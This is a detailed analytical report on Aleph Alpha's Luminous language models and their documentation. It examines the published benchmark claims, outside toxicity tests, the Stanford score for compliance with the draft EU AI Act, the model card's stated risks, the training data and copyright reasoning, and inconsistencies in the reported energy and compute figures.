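# Aleph Alpha's Luminous Model Card and Documentation

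## The Luminous models, their first documents and the June 2023 score

Luminous was a family of large language models that Aleph Alpha, an AI company in Heidelberg, Germany, sold from 2022. A large language model learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it can continue a user's text by predicting one token after another. Luminous came in three sizes: luminous-base with about 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), luminous-extended with about 30 billion and luminous-supreme with about 70 billion. All three were foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and that other organisations adapt or build into their own applications.

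Aleph Alpha was founded in 2019 and served companies and public bodies. Much of its pitch rested on being European. In the company's press release *Luminous* (16 February 2023), founder and chief executive Jonas Andrulis called the model a step towards "Europe's technological sovereignty". The company's home city, Heidelberg, was an early user. Since October 2022 it had offered a citizen assistant, Lumi, which ran on Luminous, answered questions only from data the city supplied and gave a source for every statement. A city that uses a model to answer its citizens has an interest in knowing what went into the model and where it fails.

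Buyers also had to know whether they were getting a base model or a control model. A base model is trained only to predict the next token, so it may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. The name luminous-base can mislead, because it refers to the smallest size, and luminous-supreme was also a base model. Aleph Alpha also offered what it called control models, which were Luminous models it had tuned further to follow instructions. The test results in this section are for the three base models.

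### What Aleph Alpha published

A model card is a short standard document that states what a model is, how its developer made it, what it is for and where it fails. The idea comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which Margaret Mitchell, Simone Wu and colleagues presented at a 2019 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Aleph Alpha wrote one card for the whole Luminous family, but it is uncertain when the card first appeared. The full text survives in a copy from November 2024. By then Aleph Alpha had revised the card while Stanford researchers were scoring the company's transparency, so the copy is poor evidence of what a customer could read in early 2023.

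Besides the model card, Aleph Alpha had terms and conditions, a documentation website and a performance report. The report can be firmly dated to February 2023, when Aleph Alpha announced it in a press release. The PDF version links to the documentation website, so the website must have existed by then.

Aleph Alpha's *Luminous Performance Benchmarks* covers 28 tasks, 16 of them a core set. The company ran them with the Evaluation Harness, a public testing package from the research group EleutherAI. For most tasks the package takes each multiple-choice option, computes how probable the model finds it, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. For three question-answering tasks the model has to write the answer itself, and only an exact match counts. Aleph Alpha tested OpenAI's davinci in the same way, and took the figures for BLOOM (from the BigScience project) and OPT (from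 Meta) from results that BigScience had produced with the same package. These are the average scores on the core tasks, in per cent, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| | luminous-base | luminous-extended | luminous-supreme | davinci | BLOOM | OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 13 | 30 | 70 | 175 | 176 | 175 |
| Common-sense reasoning (8 tasks) | 56.5 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 64.2 | 59.4 | 60.1 |
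| Reading comprehension (4) | 44.4 | 45.4 | 47.7 | 47.8 | 44.8 | 49.2 |
| Questions from memory (2) | 12.5 | 17.4 | 22.7 | 24.9 | 12.2 | 25.0 |
| Inference between sentences (1) | 57.0 | 57.4 | 64.3 | 56.7 | 63.2 | 56.7 |
| Classification (1) | 49.8 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 47.5 | 50.6 |
| All 16 tasks | 47.6 | 51.1 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 49.3 | 52.2 |

In the report, Aleph Alpha called these results "competitive", which is fair because Luminous-supreme beat davinci on nine of the sixteen tasks and lost on seven, with 40% of davinci's parameters. In the press release, Aleph Alpha made the stronger claim that Luminous was "on par with the world's leading AI language models" and twice as efficient as its competitors.

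The second claim is based only on the parameter count; the company published no measurement of speed or energy use with it. The first claim depends on which models count as leading. Davinci was the original GPT-3, and OpenAI had since released newer models. The press release mentions ChatGPT twice, to identify OpenAI as its developer and to describe Lumi as a similar system, but the performance report has no ChatGPT scores.

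Luminous-supreme averaged 49.3 across all 28 tasks and davinci 48.7, but the whole lead comes from one task, mrpc, in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Luminous-supreme scored 65.4 on it and davinci 39.5. Davinci's score is well below chance for a yes-or-no question, which suggests a problem with the prompt format more than an inability to recognise paraphrases. Without mrpc, davinci leads 49.1 to 48.7. The averages show only that the two models were about level on these tests.

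Aleph Alpha also wrote that performance improved with size for every type of task, but its own table shows otherwise for classification. On the core set, the score falls at each step up in size. On the extended set, it falls from 50.6 to 44.6, then rises to 56.1.

The experiment with worked examples was probably more useful to a buyer. Five solved examples in the prompt raised the average score of luminous-supreme, the largest model, from 53.4 to 56.5. Luminous-extended averaged 53.1 with the same number of examples, so a customer could nearly match luminous-supreme's original score with a model less than half its size. The gain was uneven across tasks, with luminous-supreme rising from 7.8 to 28.1 on one set of factual questions but falling from 57.7 to 44.2 on a test of pronoun resolution.

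These results measure only accuracy. Aleph Alpha reported no tests for bias, toxicity or misuse, and it used the standard English benchmarks even though it had trained Luminous on English, German, French, Italian and Spanish text. The lack of German benchmarks is strange for a company selling to German public offices.

### What outsiders measured with HELM

Stanford researchers measured some of what the company left out. They introduced HELM, a public test suite that initially covered 30 models, in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), arguing that most benchmarks measure little besides accuracy. HELM also measures calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias and toxicity. Its ranking gives a better idea of which models led. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) reports that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and a model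 from the Canadian company Cohere held the top two places. Davinci, the older OpenAI model that Aleph Alpha had matched, was not in the top two.

For toxicity, HELM's operators give a model the opening of a sentence, collect five continuations and send them to the Perspective API, an automatic service that rates how likely a text is to strike readers as rude or disrespectful. A rating above 0.5 counts as toxic. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, reprinted the scores for the models then in HELM, all three sizes of Luminous among them. Here they are beside the models from Aleph Alpha's own comparison:

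| | Toxic continuations, harmless prompts | Toxic continuations, toxic prompts | Toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| luminous-base | 1.1% | 4.1% | 12.6% |
| luminous-extended | 1.3% | 4.3% | 13.0% |
| luminous-supreme | 2.7% | 8.5% | 14.8% |
| davinci | 3.4% | 10.5% | 30.5% |
| BLOOM | 1.9% | 9.5% | 28.7% |
| OPT (175 billion) | 2.4% | 8.1% | 24.7% |

The two smaller Luminous models did well, but luminous-supreme is harder to judge. Its continuations were toxic about twice as often as those of luminous-base, and on harmless prompts they were toxic more often than those of BLOOM or OPT. Aleph Alpha presented luminous-supreme as its best model, but it was the worst of the three on this measure, which the company had not reported. However, far fewer toxic prompts drew any toxic text from it than from davinci, BLOOM or OPT. Both results make sense if its toxic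 continuations were concentrated on fewer prompts. Dividing the share of continuations that were toxic by the share of prompts that drew any toxic text gives nearly three toxic continuations out of five per such prompt for luminous-supreme, and fewer than two for davinci.

Pozzobon and colleagues, who worked at Cohere and its research lab, set out to show that the Perspective API changes over time without clear notice, so that scores from different months are not comparable. When they rated the same texts again in April 2023, Luminous's scores barely changed, most likely because HELM had added the models only recently. When they also re-rated the prompts, fewer counted as toxic, and the share of luminous-supreme's continuations rated toxic on the remaining prompts rose from 8.5% to 11.7%.

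HELM's operators count identical continuations once but still divide by five, an oddity that Pozzobon and colleagues also describe. Under the default settings, some models probably give the same continuation five times. Cohere's models topped the toxicity ranking, and for several of them the share of toxic continuations is almost exactly a fifth of the share of prompts that drew one, which is what identical continuations would produce. Luminous's figures do not show that pattern, so comparing it with davinci is safer than comparing it with Cohere. A polite model can still assume that every nurse is a woman, and HELM scores this kind of bias separately from toxicity.

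Luminous stayed in the HELM programme that December, when *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) listed all three sizes among the models run for a slimmer edition that tested only capabilities. HELM ranks models by mean win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged over the tests. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* shows that a model can rise in this ranking because a slightly weaker sibling is added, which gives it easy wins. The top two models in HELM changed places depending on whether a smaller Cohere model was included. The same effect could have raised Luminous-supreme's rank, since its two siblings were also in the comparison.

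The HELM runs also show that Luminous was a functioning language model, since Stanford's team ran it with usage credits from Aleph Alpha. Dingemanse (2025) later wondered whether it had ever been one, writing for the European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how open "open" models really are. Dingemanse also suggested that another provider's model might have been running under the Luminous name, and tests through an API cannot rule that out.

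### The June 2023 assessment

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its draft of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. The next day four Stanford researchers published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023). They found 22 requirements in the draft that applied to providers of foundation models, and scored ten big providers on 12 of them.

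The other ten fell away for reasons that *Methodology*, a file in the project's repository, sets out. Five made little sense before the law was in force, such as entry in an EU database that did not yet exist. Two were trivial (the provider's name and the model's name). One concerned keeping documents for ten years, longer than foundation models had been around, and the remaining two overlapped with other requirements. What was left could be judged from public information. Each requirement carried 0 to 4 points, for a maximum of 48, and *Rubric for Grading Foundation Model Providers’ Compliance* fixes what a provider had to disclose:

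| Requirement | What earned points |
|---|---|
| Data sources | One each: a vague description; the training stages; the sizes of the sources; specific sources |
| Data governance | From a vague mention up to an explicit rule that all data must pass governance measures |
| Copyrighted data | From a vague acknowledgement up to a fine separation of copyrighted from other material |
| Compute | One each: model size; training time and hardware; total operations; wider context |
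| Energy | One each: energy used; emissions; how measured; steps to reduce them |
| Capabilities and limitations | From a vague description up to a detailed one with evaluations or examples |
| Risks and mitigations | One each: risks; mitigations; how well these work; why the remaining risks cannot be mitigated |
| Evaluations | One each: accuracy on several benchmarks; unintentional harms such as bias; intentional harms; other factors |
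| Testing | Up to two for internal tests; one for outside evaluation; one for outside attack tests |
| Machine-generated content | Up to three for disclosure on the provider's own service; one for a mechanism that works beyond it |
| Member states | Two for naming the EU countries served or excluded; four for detail country by country |
| Downstream documentation | From a general acknowledgement up to a clear way of supplying documents to developers |

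The two lead authors scored every provider separately. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All four authors then resolved the differences through discussion.

Luminous received 5 points out of 48. DailyAI's *Stanford study tests foundational AI model compliance against the EU AI Act* gives 7 for Anthropic and 36 for BLOOM, the highest total. Tech Brew (2023) lists 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Aleph Alpha, Anthropic and the Israeli company AI21 Labs were the only providers to score below a quarter of the available points.

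The total of five points does not show how Aleph Alpha earned them, but the repository for Stanford CRFM's *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act* has a folder with a written reason for every grade. A rough application of the rubric to what was public by the spring of 2023 gives six points. Aleph Alpha had stated the sizes of its models (one point under compute) and reported accuracy on several benchmarks (one under evaluations). Stanford's HELM team had tested the models from outside the company (one under testing). Aleph Alpha had described its data sources vaguely, as a "curated multilingual corpus" in five languages (one under data sources). It also had a documentation site, and relevant documentation earns two points even if it is unclear how it reaches developers. The graders must therefore have been stricter than this reading on at least one of these items,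 or not have counted it. Aleph Alpha's performance report gave no figures for energy or emissions and did not discuss copyright, risks or mitigations, which helps explain the missing points.

Several of these gaps were common. Bommasani and colleagues found that many providers scored 0 or 1 on copyright, energy, risk mitigation and evaluation, and that none of the ten explained why its remaining risks could not be mitigated. They also found that developers who let anyone download their models tended to do well on data and compute, where EleutherAI scored 19 of 20, while those who offered access only through an API did better on deployment, where Google's PaLM 2 scored 11 of 12. Aleph Alpha sold access through an API, so one would expect it to have scored at least some points on deployment. But its total of 5 across all twelve requirements was less than half of what Google earned on the three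 deployment requirements alone, so its closed release does not explain its low score.

Some of the shortfall may reflect the test more than the company. The draft required providers to prepare technical documentation for developers who build on their models, and a firm that sells to companies and public offices could give that documentation to its customers privately. Stanford's graders counted only what was public. The energy duty carried four of the 48 points, although it was not to apply until the EU had published the relevant standards. The graders also made clear that they were not offering a genuine legal reading of the draft, which was still under negotiation. These points don't explain the copyright result, since the draft asked for a publicly available summary, or why other providers scored five times as much on the same rubric.

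The score of 5 measures disclosure, not how safe or how good Luminous was. Bommasani and colleagues thought most of the gaps would be easy to close, and invited providers to respond to their scores. Aleph Alpha gave Stanford detailed answers later, for the Foundation Model Transparency Index of May 2024.

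## What the model card says about use, limitations and bias

Aleph Alpha's answers to the index help date its model card. For each indicator, a line in the transparency report headed "New disclosure?" shows whether the information was already public when the May 2024 edition began. Aleph Alpha's descriptions of the models' limitations and risks, and the sample outputs it used to demonstrate them, predate 2024. Its explanations of how it mitigated those risks, approved releases and enforced its rules of use were new, as was its explanation of how customers could appeal. Before 2024, customers could therefore read much more about what might go wrong with Luminous than about what the company did to prevent it. The labels date only the information, and Aleph Alpha may have revised the exact wording later.

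### Intended and discouraged uses

In the card, Aleph Alpha presented Luminous as a set of modules for larger applications. The application sends the model a well-designed prompt and uses the text it returns. Good prompts matter a great deal with a base model, because it only continues text. A developer who wants to sort complaints by department can't expect to get a label just by asking for one. A better prompt lists a few complaints, each followed by the right department, and ends with the new complaint and a blank for its department, so that the most natural continuation is the label.

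Aleph Alpha also suggested using luminous-base for classification and labelling, luminous-extended for extracting information and simplifying language, and luminous-supreme for creative writing. The company's own benchmarks offer mixed support for the suggestion on classification, since luminous-base beat luminous-supreme on the core set but not on the extended one. They offer no support for the suggestion on creative writing, because every task in the performance report had a fixed correct answer.

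The card rules out illegal uses. It also discourages using the models for high-stakes decisions or to support a user's wellbeing, because they are not reliable enough. A base model is trained to continue a text as similar texts tend to continue, not to help the person who wrote it, so a despairing message may well get a despairing reply.

This caution is in tension with the company's marketing. In a press release of 13 April 2023, Aleph Alpha announced a feature for tracing Luminous's answers to their sources, and Andrulis said it would enable "critical tasks in law, healthcare, and banking". Many decisions in those fields are high-stakes in the ordinary sense. The two positions are compatible if the model only finds passages for a lawyer or doctor who then decides, and Andrulis did speak of customers using their own verified knowledge. But a buyer who read only the press release would have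 thought Luminous suitable for much more than a buyer who read the model card.

### Six risks and five sample prompts

Aleph Alpha sorted the risks into six categories: harmful language, systematic bias, outdated knowledge, political bias, being mistaken for a human, and other errors. It recommended countermeasures for each but left most of the work to the customer.

Harmful language is the easiest of the six to act on, because it is often visible in a single output. A customer can write prompts that set the tone, choose a control model, or run a classifier over each output before anyone reads it. Systematic bias can go undetected despite these measures, because the pattern appears only when someone tallies many outputs from the same application.

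Models have outdated knowledge because their training data stops at some date, but an application can compensate fairly well by putting current documents into the prompt and restricting the answer to them. Heidelberg's assistant Lumi worked this way. For political bias, customers again have to rely on careful prompts and checks on the output, and the hard part is deciding what a neutral answer would look like. Only an application's operator can keep users from mistaking the model for a human, by telling them that a machine wrote the text. For the remaining category, "other errors", the only general protection is to check the output before relying on it.

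The card illustrates the model's failures with completions of prompts about war, a software engineer, the US president, a Bundestag election and a square root. Aleph Alpha deserves credit for printing them, because few vendors like to show their product failing, and buyers learn more from a concrete failure than from a sentence about "potential biases".

Still, a single completion proves only that the model can produce such a text. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different text on the next run. A reader can't tell from one example how often the failure happens, or whether luminous-supreme fails less often than luminous-base.

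How much a single output shows depends on the prompt. The US president example is the strongest evidence. If the training data ended before a change of president, every run has the same gap, so one wrong answer shows most of the problem. A wrong square root is less informative, because the model may have memorized common roots and fail on unusual ones. Testing a hundred numbers of different lengths would settle this with little effort. The software engineer prompt is the weakest evidence. One "he" is no sign of bias, since many software engineers are men. To find a bias, a tester would have to sample several hundred continuations, count the pronouns, do the same for other occupations and compare the results with some standard, such as the real share of women in each job. The tester would also have to repeat this in the other languages. German, French, Italian and Spanish mark gender on many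 job titles, so the prompt itself often indicates the gender, and an English result may not apply to them.

For harmful language, a buyer could have used HELM's toxicity rates to choose between the three sizes, which the card's examples don't allow.

### The "unbiased" authors

Aleph Alpha stated that its training data reflected an "unbiased demographic distribution" of authors. This seems to conflict with its warning that the models may show systematic bias.

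The claim and the warning could both be true. Even a perfectly representative sample of Europeans would hold prejudices, and a model trained on their writing would pick these up.

The claim is hard to verify. A distribution is unbiased only relative to some population, which here could be everyone in the world, everyone who speaks one of the five training languages, or everyone who publishes online. These populations differ greatly in age, income and country. To check the claim, Aleph Alpha would have needed demographic data on the people who wrote the training texts, which web pages and books seldom record. People who write a lot in public are also not a random sample of literate people.

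Perhaps the company meant only that it had not selected authors by sex, age or origin. That would be reasonable to disclose, but it describes only the company's procedure. If the available text over-represents some groups, collecting it without regard to demographics preserves the imbalance. Buyers should trust the warning over the claim, especially if they plan to use Luminous on applications for jobs or benefits.

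### Raw models and control models

Aleph Alpha delivered its base models raw and left customers to align them, that is, to make their behaviour fit the application and its users. A decent argument for this is that customers need different things. A newspaper that wants to detect insults in its comment section needs a model that can process them, while a city's citizen assistant should never produce one. A single set of restrictions built into the model would suit neither very well.

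The argument depends on there always being an application between the model and the reader. Aleph Alpha's Playground, a web page for trying out the models, let people use them directly. The Deutsche Nationalbibliothek's *Generative KI* (2023), a set of slides for a December 2023 congress, uses an unfiltered luminous-supreme completion from the Playground as its example of the risks of generative AI. The slides also place control over the output in the application, on top of the model's general abilities. The card divides responsibility the same way, which means that anyone who used a base model in the Playground got none of that protection.

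Customers who did not want to align a model themselves could choose a control model. According to *Control AI*, Hahn's article for the German technology site heise, Aleph Alpha likened the process to the one behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, but carried it out automatically and without human feedback. OpenAI had people write example answers and then rank the answers its model produced, and it trained on both. Aleph Alpha fine-tuned its models on examples of instructions and good responses, including harmless answers to problematic prompts. This method is simpler and cheaper, but the model is trained only on answers it should give. No one ranks its own bad answers below better ones, so its behaviour on prompts unlike the training examples is harder to predict.

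Aleph Alpha offered a before-and-after table as evidence that the tuning worked. It has two examples, both from one control model. Two harmless answers are compatible with a very wide range of failure rates. A model that gives harmful answers to 77% of such prompts would still give two harmless answers out of two about one time in twenty. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 harmless answers in a row.

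A more basic flaw in the election example is that its prompt is worded differently in the two tables. Base models are very sensitive to wording, so the same base model might have given a harmless answer to the second prompt without any tuning. The election example therefore can't show that the tuning made the difference, which leaves only one example to support the comparison.

Aleph Alpha had both versions of the model, so it could easily have run a fair test by giving them the same few hundred prompts under the same settings and collecting several answers to each. It could have used HELM's toxicity prompts, which were public, to test for harmful language. Instead, when it announced the control models, it relied on another single example, a question that it said luminous-supreme-control answered correctly "while ChatGPT struggles".

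None of this means that the control models were unsafe. Fine-tuning on harmless answers generally reduces harmful output, and it probably did so here, but the table doesn't show by how much.

### Tracing answers with AtMan

The feature that Aleph Alpha announced in April 2023 is better supported by research. It builds on *AtMan* (2023), a paper on explaining the outputs of transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. The Decoder's *German AI startup cracks chatbot black box* credits the method to researchers from Aleph Alpha, TU Darmstadt, the research centre Hessian.AI and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence.

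A transformer processes each token partly by drawing on other tokens in the text. Numbers called attention scores determine how much it draws on each one. AtMan, short for attention manipulation, changes these scores and measures what happens to the output:

1. Run the model normally and record the probability it gives to the answer in question.
2. Choose one token of the input, scale down the attention scores that point to it throughout the network, and run the model again.
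3. Compare the probability of the same answer in the two runs. The influence of the token is the logarithm of the original probability minus the logarithm of the new one.
4. Repeat this for the other tokens, and display the results as a map over the input.

Suppose the model gives the answer "1386" a probability of 0.80. If suppressing the token for a date in the source text lowers this to 0.20, the date's influence is ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.39. If suppressing the word "the" lowers it only to 0.79, the influence of "the" is about 0.01. A token's influence is negative if suppressing it makes the answer more likely. This is presumably how the product could show passages that "contradict" an answer as well as those that caused it.

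Images need an extra step because neighbouring patches often carry nearly the same information, so suppressing one changes little while the others remain. The researchers therefore suppress patches with similar internal representations together.

AtMan's main advantage is that it uses less memory than competing gradient-based methods. Those methods work backwards through the network to calculate how the output depends on each input, which takes almost twice as much memory as running the model normally. AtMan only needs forward runs, which a company can carry out in parallel on the hardware it already uses to serve customers. However, a prompt of a thousand tokens needs a thousand extra runs, unless the user accepts scores for whole sentences. On benchmarks for text and for images combined with text, the researchers found that AtMan outperformed the gradient-based methods on several measures.

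These results support the claim that AtMan finds influential parts of the input. Aleph Alpha went further and announced the "successful prevention of hallucinations" (plausible but false statements), but gave no error rates. An application could withhold any answer that no trustworthy source matched, and this filter should catch many invented answers. For example, if a customer supplies a contract and no sentence in it has much influence on the answer, the model probably drew the answer from its training.

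But a passage can influence an answer without supporting it. A model can depend heavily on a clause in the contract and still misread it, for instance by missing an exception. AtMan would highlight the clause even though the answer was wrong. A lawyer who reads the highlighted clause could catch the mistake quickly, which makes the tool useful to experts. An automatic filter that checks only for influence would miss it.

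AtMan is also of little help with most of the card's own demonstrations, although Aleph Alpha presented it partly as an answer to worries about invisible bias in AI. When a model continues a sentence about a software engineer with "he", AtMan can only show how much each word of the prompt influenced that output, and it will most likely point to "software engineer". The cause lies in the training data, which AtMan does not examine.

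### Releases and enforcement

A committee at Aleph Alpha decided on the release of new models. The company knew little about how customers used the models after release because it did not log their prompts. It relied on publicly known violations and whistleblowers for enforcement, and gave customers a way to appeal.

Aleph Alpha didn't log prompts, which was a selling point as much as a gap. Public offices and companies put confidential material into prompts, and a vendor that keeps no copy can't leak it, misuse it or hand it over. Reading customers' prompts would also have been odd for a company that marketed itself on European sovereignty.

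The drawback is that Aleph Alpha could learn only of misuse that left a trace elsewhere. If someone used Luminous to flood a forum with propaganda, a journalist might find out and report it. If an employer used it to reject job applicants, the applicants would see only a rejection letter and have no reason to suspect a language model, let alone know which one. Only someone inside the employer could tell Aleph Alpha. Such high-stakes decisions are among the uses the card discourages, but this system is least likely to detect them.

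Without logs, the company also could not count how often its models produced harmful or biased text in real use, or check whether customers who switched to a control model had fewer problems. It could still have measured both before release, using its own test prompts or data from customers who agreed to share it. Providing only a two-example table is therefore a more serious omission than it would be for a company that monitors its service.

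## What the model card discloses about data, compute and emissions

Aleph Alpha gave more detail about how it made the Luminous models than about how well its safeguards worked. The model card breaks down the training data by type of source and lists each model's energy use and carbon emissions. Some of these figures differ from those in the company's other documents, so anyone using them has to work out which are right.

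Some of this information was public well before the index. The performance report of February 2023 already gave the parameter counts, the five languages and rough token counts. The carbon figures are harder to date. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) lists two companies that newly disclosed their emissions, AI21 Labs and Writer, an American company that sells language models to businesses, so Aleph Alpha's emissions must have been public before that edition began. They probably weren't public in June 2023, because figures for energy and emissions would have earned two points in an assessment that gave the company only five in total. Aleph Alpha's transparency report marks its answers on labour, among others, as new disclosures. According to these answers, everyone who worked on the data was an employee in Germany, protected by German law.

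### The training data

Aleph Alpha collected about 1.07 trillion tokens of text. The token counts in this table follow from the percentages:

| Source | Share | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawls | 71% | about 760 billion |
| Books | 20% | about 210 billion |
| Political and legal texts | 5% | about 50 billion |
| Wikipedia, news and other sources | about 4% | about 40 billion |

None of the models trained on the whole collection. Luminous-base trained on about 400 billion tokens and luminous-supreme on somewhat under 600 billion, little more than half the collection. The percentages match a model's actual training data only if Aleph Alpha sampled evenly from every source. Developers often sample books and Wikipedia more heavily than web pages, so a model can train on the same article several times and never on most of the web pages. That would matter to authors, because models are more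 likely to reproduce passages that appear repeatedly in their training data.

Books make up a large share of the data. Their 210 billion tokens equal about two million books, if a typical book is 100,000 tokens. Political and legal texts are a small share but suit a company that sells to public offices. Aleph Alpha left out computer code. The models would still have seen a little code in web pages, but a customer who wanted help with programming had good reason to use a different model.

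Aleph Alpha filtered the text with a language classifier, which picks out text in the wanted languages, and a quality classifier, which is meant to separate readable prose from spam, menus and garbled pages. Quality classifiers usually do this by comparing each page with examples that the developer considers good. They therefore favour people who write like those examples, which makes the company's "unbiased" description of its authors harder to defend.

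Aleph Alpha used no filter for harmful content. A fluent racist essay can pass both classifiers, and a model trained on such essays can continue one. One reason to leave them in is that crude filters also delete texts that discuss racism or quote insults to condemn them. But without a filter, customers have more harmful output to catch.

The missing filter can't fully explain luminous-supreme's higher toxicity in the HELM tests, because the other two Luminous models were trained on the same data collection and did well in those tests.

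### Copyright and the duty to delete

Training a model involves copying texts, which normally requires the rights holder's permission. Aleph Alpha relied on an exception for text and data mining. Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) obliges member states to allow copies of "lawfully accessible works" for this purpose, and Germany did so in Section 44b of its Copyright Act.

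Section 44b, in the English translation hosted by the German legal database juris, defines text and data mining as the automated analysis of digital works to gather information, "in particular regarding patterns, trends and correlations". Anyone may copy works for this purpose if the rightholder has not reserved the use and they delete the copies once the mining no longer requires them. For works online, a reservation counts only if it is machine-readable.

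Aleph Alpha gave this second condition as its reason for refusing outsiders access to the training data. It wrote that under the Copyright Act "data used for training is to be deleted after use", so it could not pass the data on. Bommasani and colleagues single this out as the most notable public justification any developer gave for withholding information.

The argument is partly right. A company that relies on Section 44b can't keep a permanent public archive of other people's books. A simpler argument was available, because the section permits copying for analysis but doesn't cover distributing the copies. A company would therefore need another legal basis to give them to outsiders, even before it had to delete them.

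But the duty is narrower than Aleph Alpha's paraphrase suggests. It applies only once the copies are "no longer needed", and a company that plans to train more models on the same collection can argue that it still needs them. The duty also covers only copies that depend on the exception. That excludes old books whose copyright has expired and statutes, which German law leaves free of copyright, so Aleph Alpha could have shared those parts of the collection.

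A developer can delete its training texts and still keep a record of what they were. Aleph Alpha could have kept and published a list of its datasets, the web domains it drew on most, and the share of text under each kind of licence. It named only a few datasets and gave no account of licences, copyright status or personal data. So a novelist can't find out from the card whether a particular novel was among the books, and a newspaper can't find out whether Aleph Alpha respected its opt-out. A missing record is hard to reconstruct once the texts are gone.

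Few competitors did better. In the 2024 index, only the group behind StarCoder, a model for writing code, satisfied the indicators on the data's creators, copyright status, licences and personal information. Bommasani and colleagues attribute developers' general reluctance to open their data to legal risk, since doing so may expose copyrighted, private or illegal material. StarCoder's developers had an easier task because much public code carries a licence that allows reuse, unlike most books and web pages.

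It was also uncertain whether the exception covered AI training at all. The Hamburg Regional Court was the first German court to address the question at length, on 27 September 2024, after Aleph Alpha had answered the index. The case concerned LAION, an organisation that publishes lists of links to images for training AI. *German Regional Court (Landgericht) of Hamburg paves the way* (Pukas and Nordemann, 2024) reports that the court held that copying works to create such lists is text and data mining under Section 44b. That helps Aleph Alpha's position. However, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?* points out, the court commented extensively on the exception for commercial users but did not have to decide whether it applied. The court also ruled on building a dataset, which comes a step before training a model.

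### Why the largest model emitted less carbon

Aleph Alpha reports in the model card that training luminous-extended used 93 megawatt-hours (MWh) of energy and training luminous-supreme used 266 MWh. However, luminous-supreme has lower carbon emissions.

Training one model can use more electricity than training another yet emit less carbon, because emissions are the energy used multiplied by the carbon emitted per unit of energy. Luminous-supreme used 2.9 times as much electricity as luminous-extended, so its electricity must have been less than 35% as carbon-intensive. If the electricity for luminous-extended emitted 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, as on a grid that burns a good deal of coal and gas, its training would have emitted about 37 tonnes. Luminous-supreme could have emitted less than that only if its electricity emitted under 140 grams per kilowatt-hour.

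The lower figure is therefore due to the electricity supply and does not show that Aleph Alpha trained more efficiently. A buyer who compares the two models on emissions alone would draw the wrong conclusion about which took more resources. Reported emissions also depend on how a developer counts them. The operator of a data centre in a coal-heavy region can buy renewable power certificates and report almost no emissions, while the local grid burns as much coal as before.

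### Do the numbers fit together?

For luminous-supreme, the company's documents disagree on three quantities:

| | Model card | Another Aleph Alpha document |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | about 560 billion | about 588 billion (performance report) |
| Energy | 266 MWh | 93 MWh (transparency report) |
| Operations | 2.4 × 10²³ or 5.0 × 10²³, depending on the method | 2.98 × 10²³ (transparency report) |

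The two operation counts under the model card come from applying the two standard methods in Epoch AI's *Estimation* to the card's figures, and are not Aleph Alpha's own. Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps a database of how much computation went into notable models.

The first method counts the arithmetic operations in training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. For luminous-supreme, that is 6 × 70 billion parameters × 560 billion tokens, or about 2.4 × 10²³ operations.

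The second method multiplies the hours that the GPUs (the chips that do the training) ran by their speed. With the card's figures for both, the result is about 5.0 × 10²³, more than double.

Much of the gap could come from the speed given in the card. Chips in large training runs spend a lot of time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and Epoch AI puts their typical output at 30% to 50% of the maximum. If the card gives a maximum speed, the two results fit well, because 2.4 is 47% of 5.0. If it gives an average that Aleph Alpha measured during training, the chips did much more work than the first method includes. Some of the extra work would be recalculating intermediate results, which developers often discard to save memory. This raises the six operations to about eight. Crashes, restarts and test runs could account for the rest.

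Recomputation may also explain the figure in the transparency report. Eight operations per parameter per token give a total of 3.1 × 10²³, within about 5% of the reported 2.98 × 10²³. Aleph Alpha may have counted all the operations its chips performed, including recomputation, while the first method counts only those that training requires.

The difference in tokens is small and may come from assuming that all training steps were the same size. Aleph Alpha trained luminous-supreme in 230,000 steps. If each step had used as many tokens as a step for luminous-extended, the total would be 588 billion, the number in the performance report. Perhaps some of the steps for luminous-supreme were in fact smaller. Using 588 billion tokens raises the first estimate only to 2.5 × 10²³.

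The two energy figures can't both be right, and the card's own entry for luminous-extended suggests what went wrong: the transparency report gives luminous-supreme exactly the number that the card gives the smaller model. Other companies' figures offer an independent check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) repeats the compute and energy that AI21 Labs had disclosed a year earlier, and the 2024 edition has the same figures for Writer. Dividing energy by operations gives a rough measure of efficiency:

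| Training run | Energy (MWh) | Operations | MWh per 10²¹ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-2 | 570–760 | 6.0 × 10²³ | 0.95–1.27 |
| Writer, Palmyra-X | 812 | 8.2 × 10²³ | 0.99 |
| luminous-supreme, card's energy, lower estimate | 266 | 2.4 × 10²³ | 1.13 |
| luminous-supreme, card's energy, reported operations | 266 | 2.98 × 10²³ | 0.89 |
| luminous-supreme, card's energy, higher estimate | 266 | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.53 |
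| luminous-supreme, transparency report | 93 | 2.98 × 10²³ | 0.31 |
| luminous-extended, card | 93 | 0.7–1.1 × 10²³ | 0.9–1.3 |

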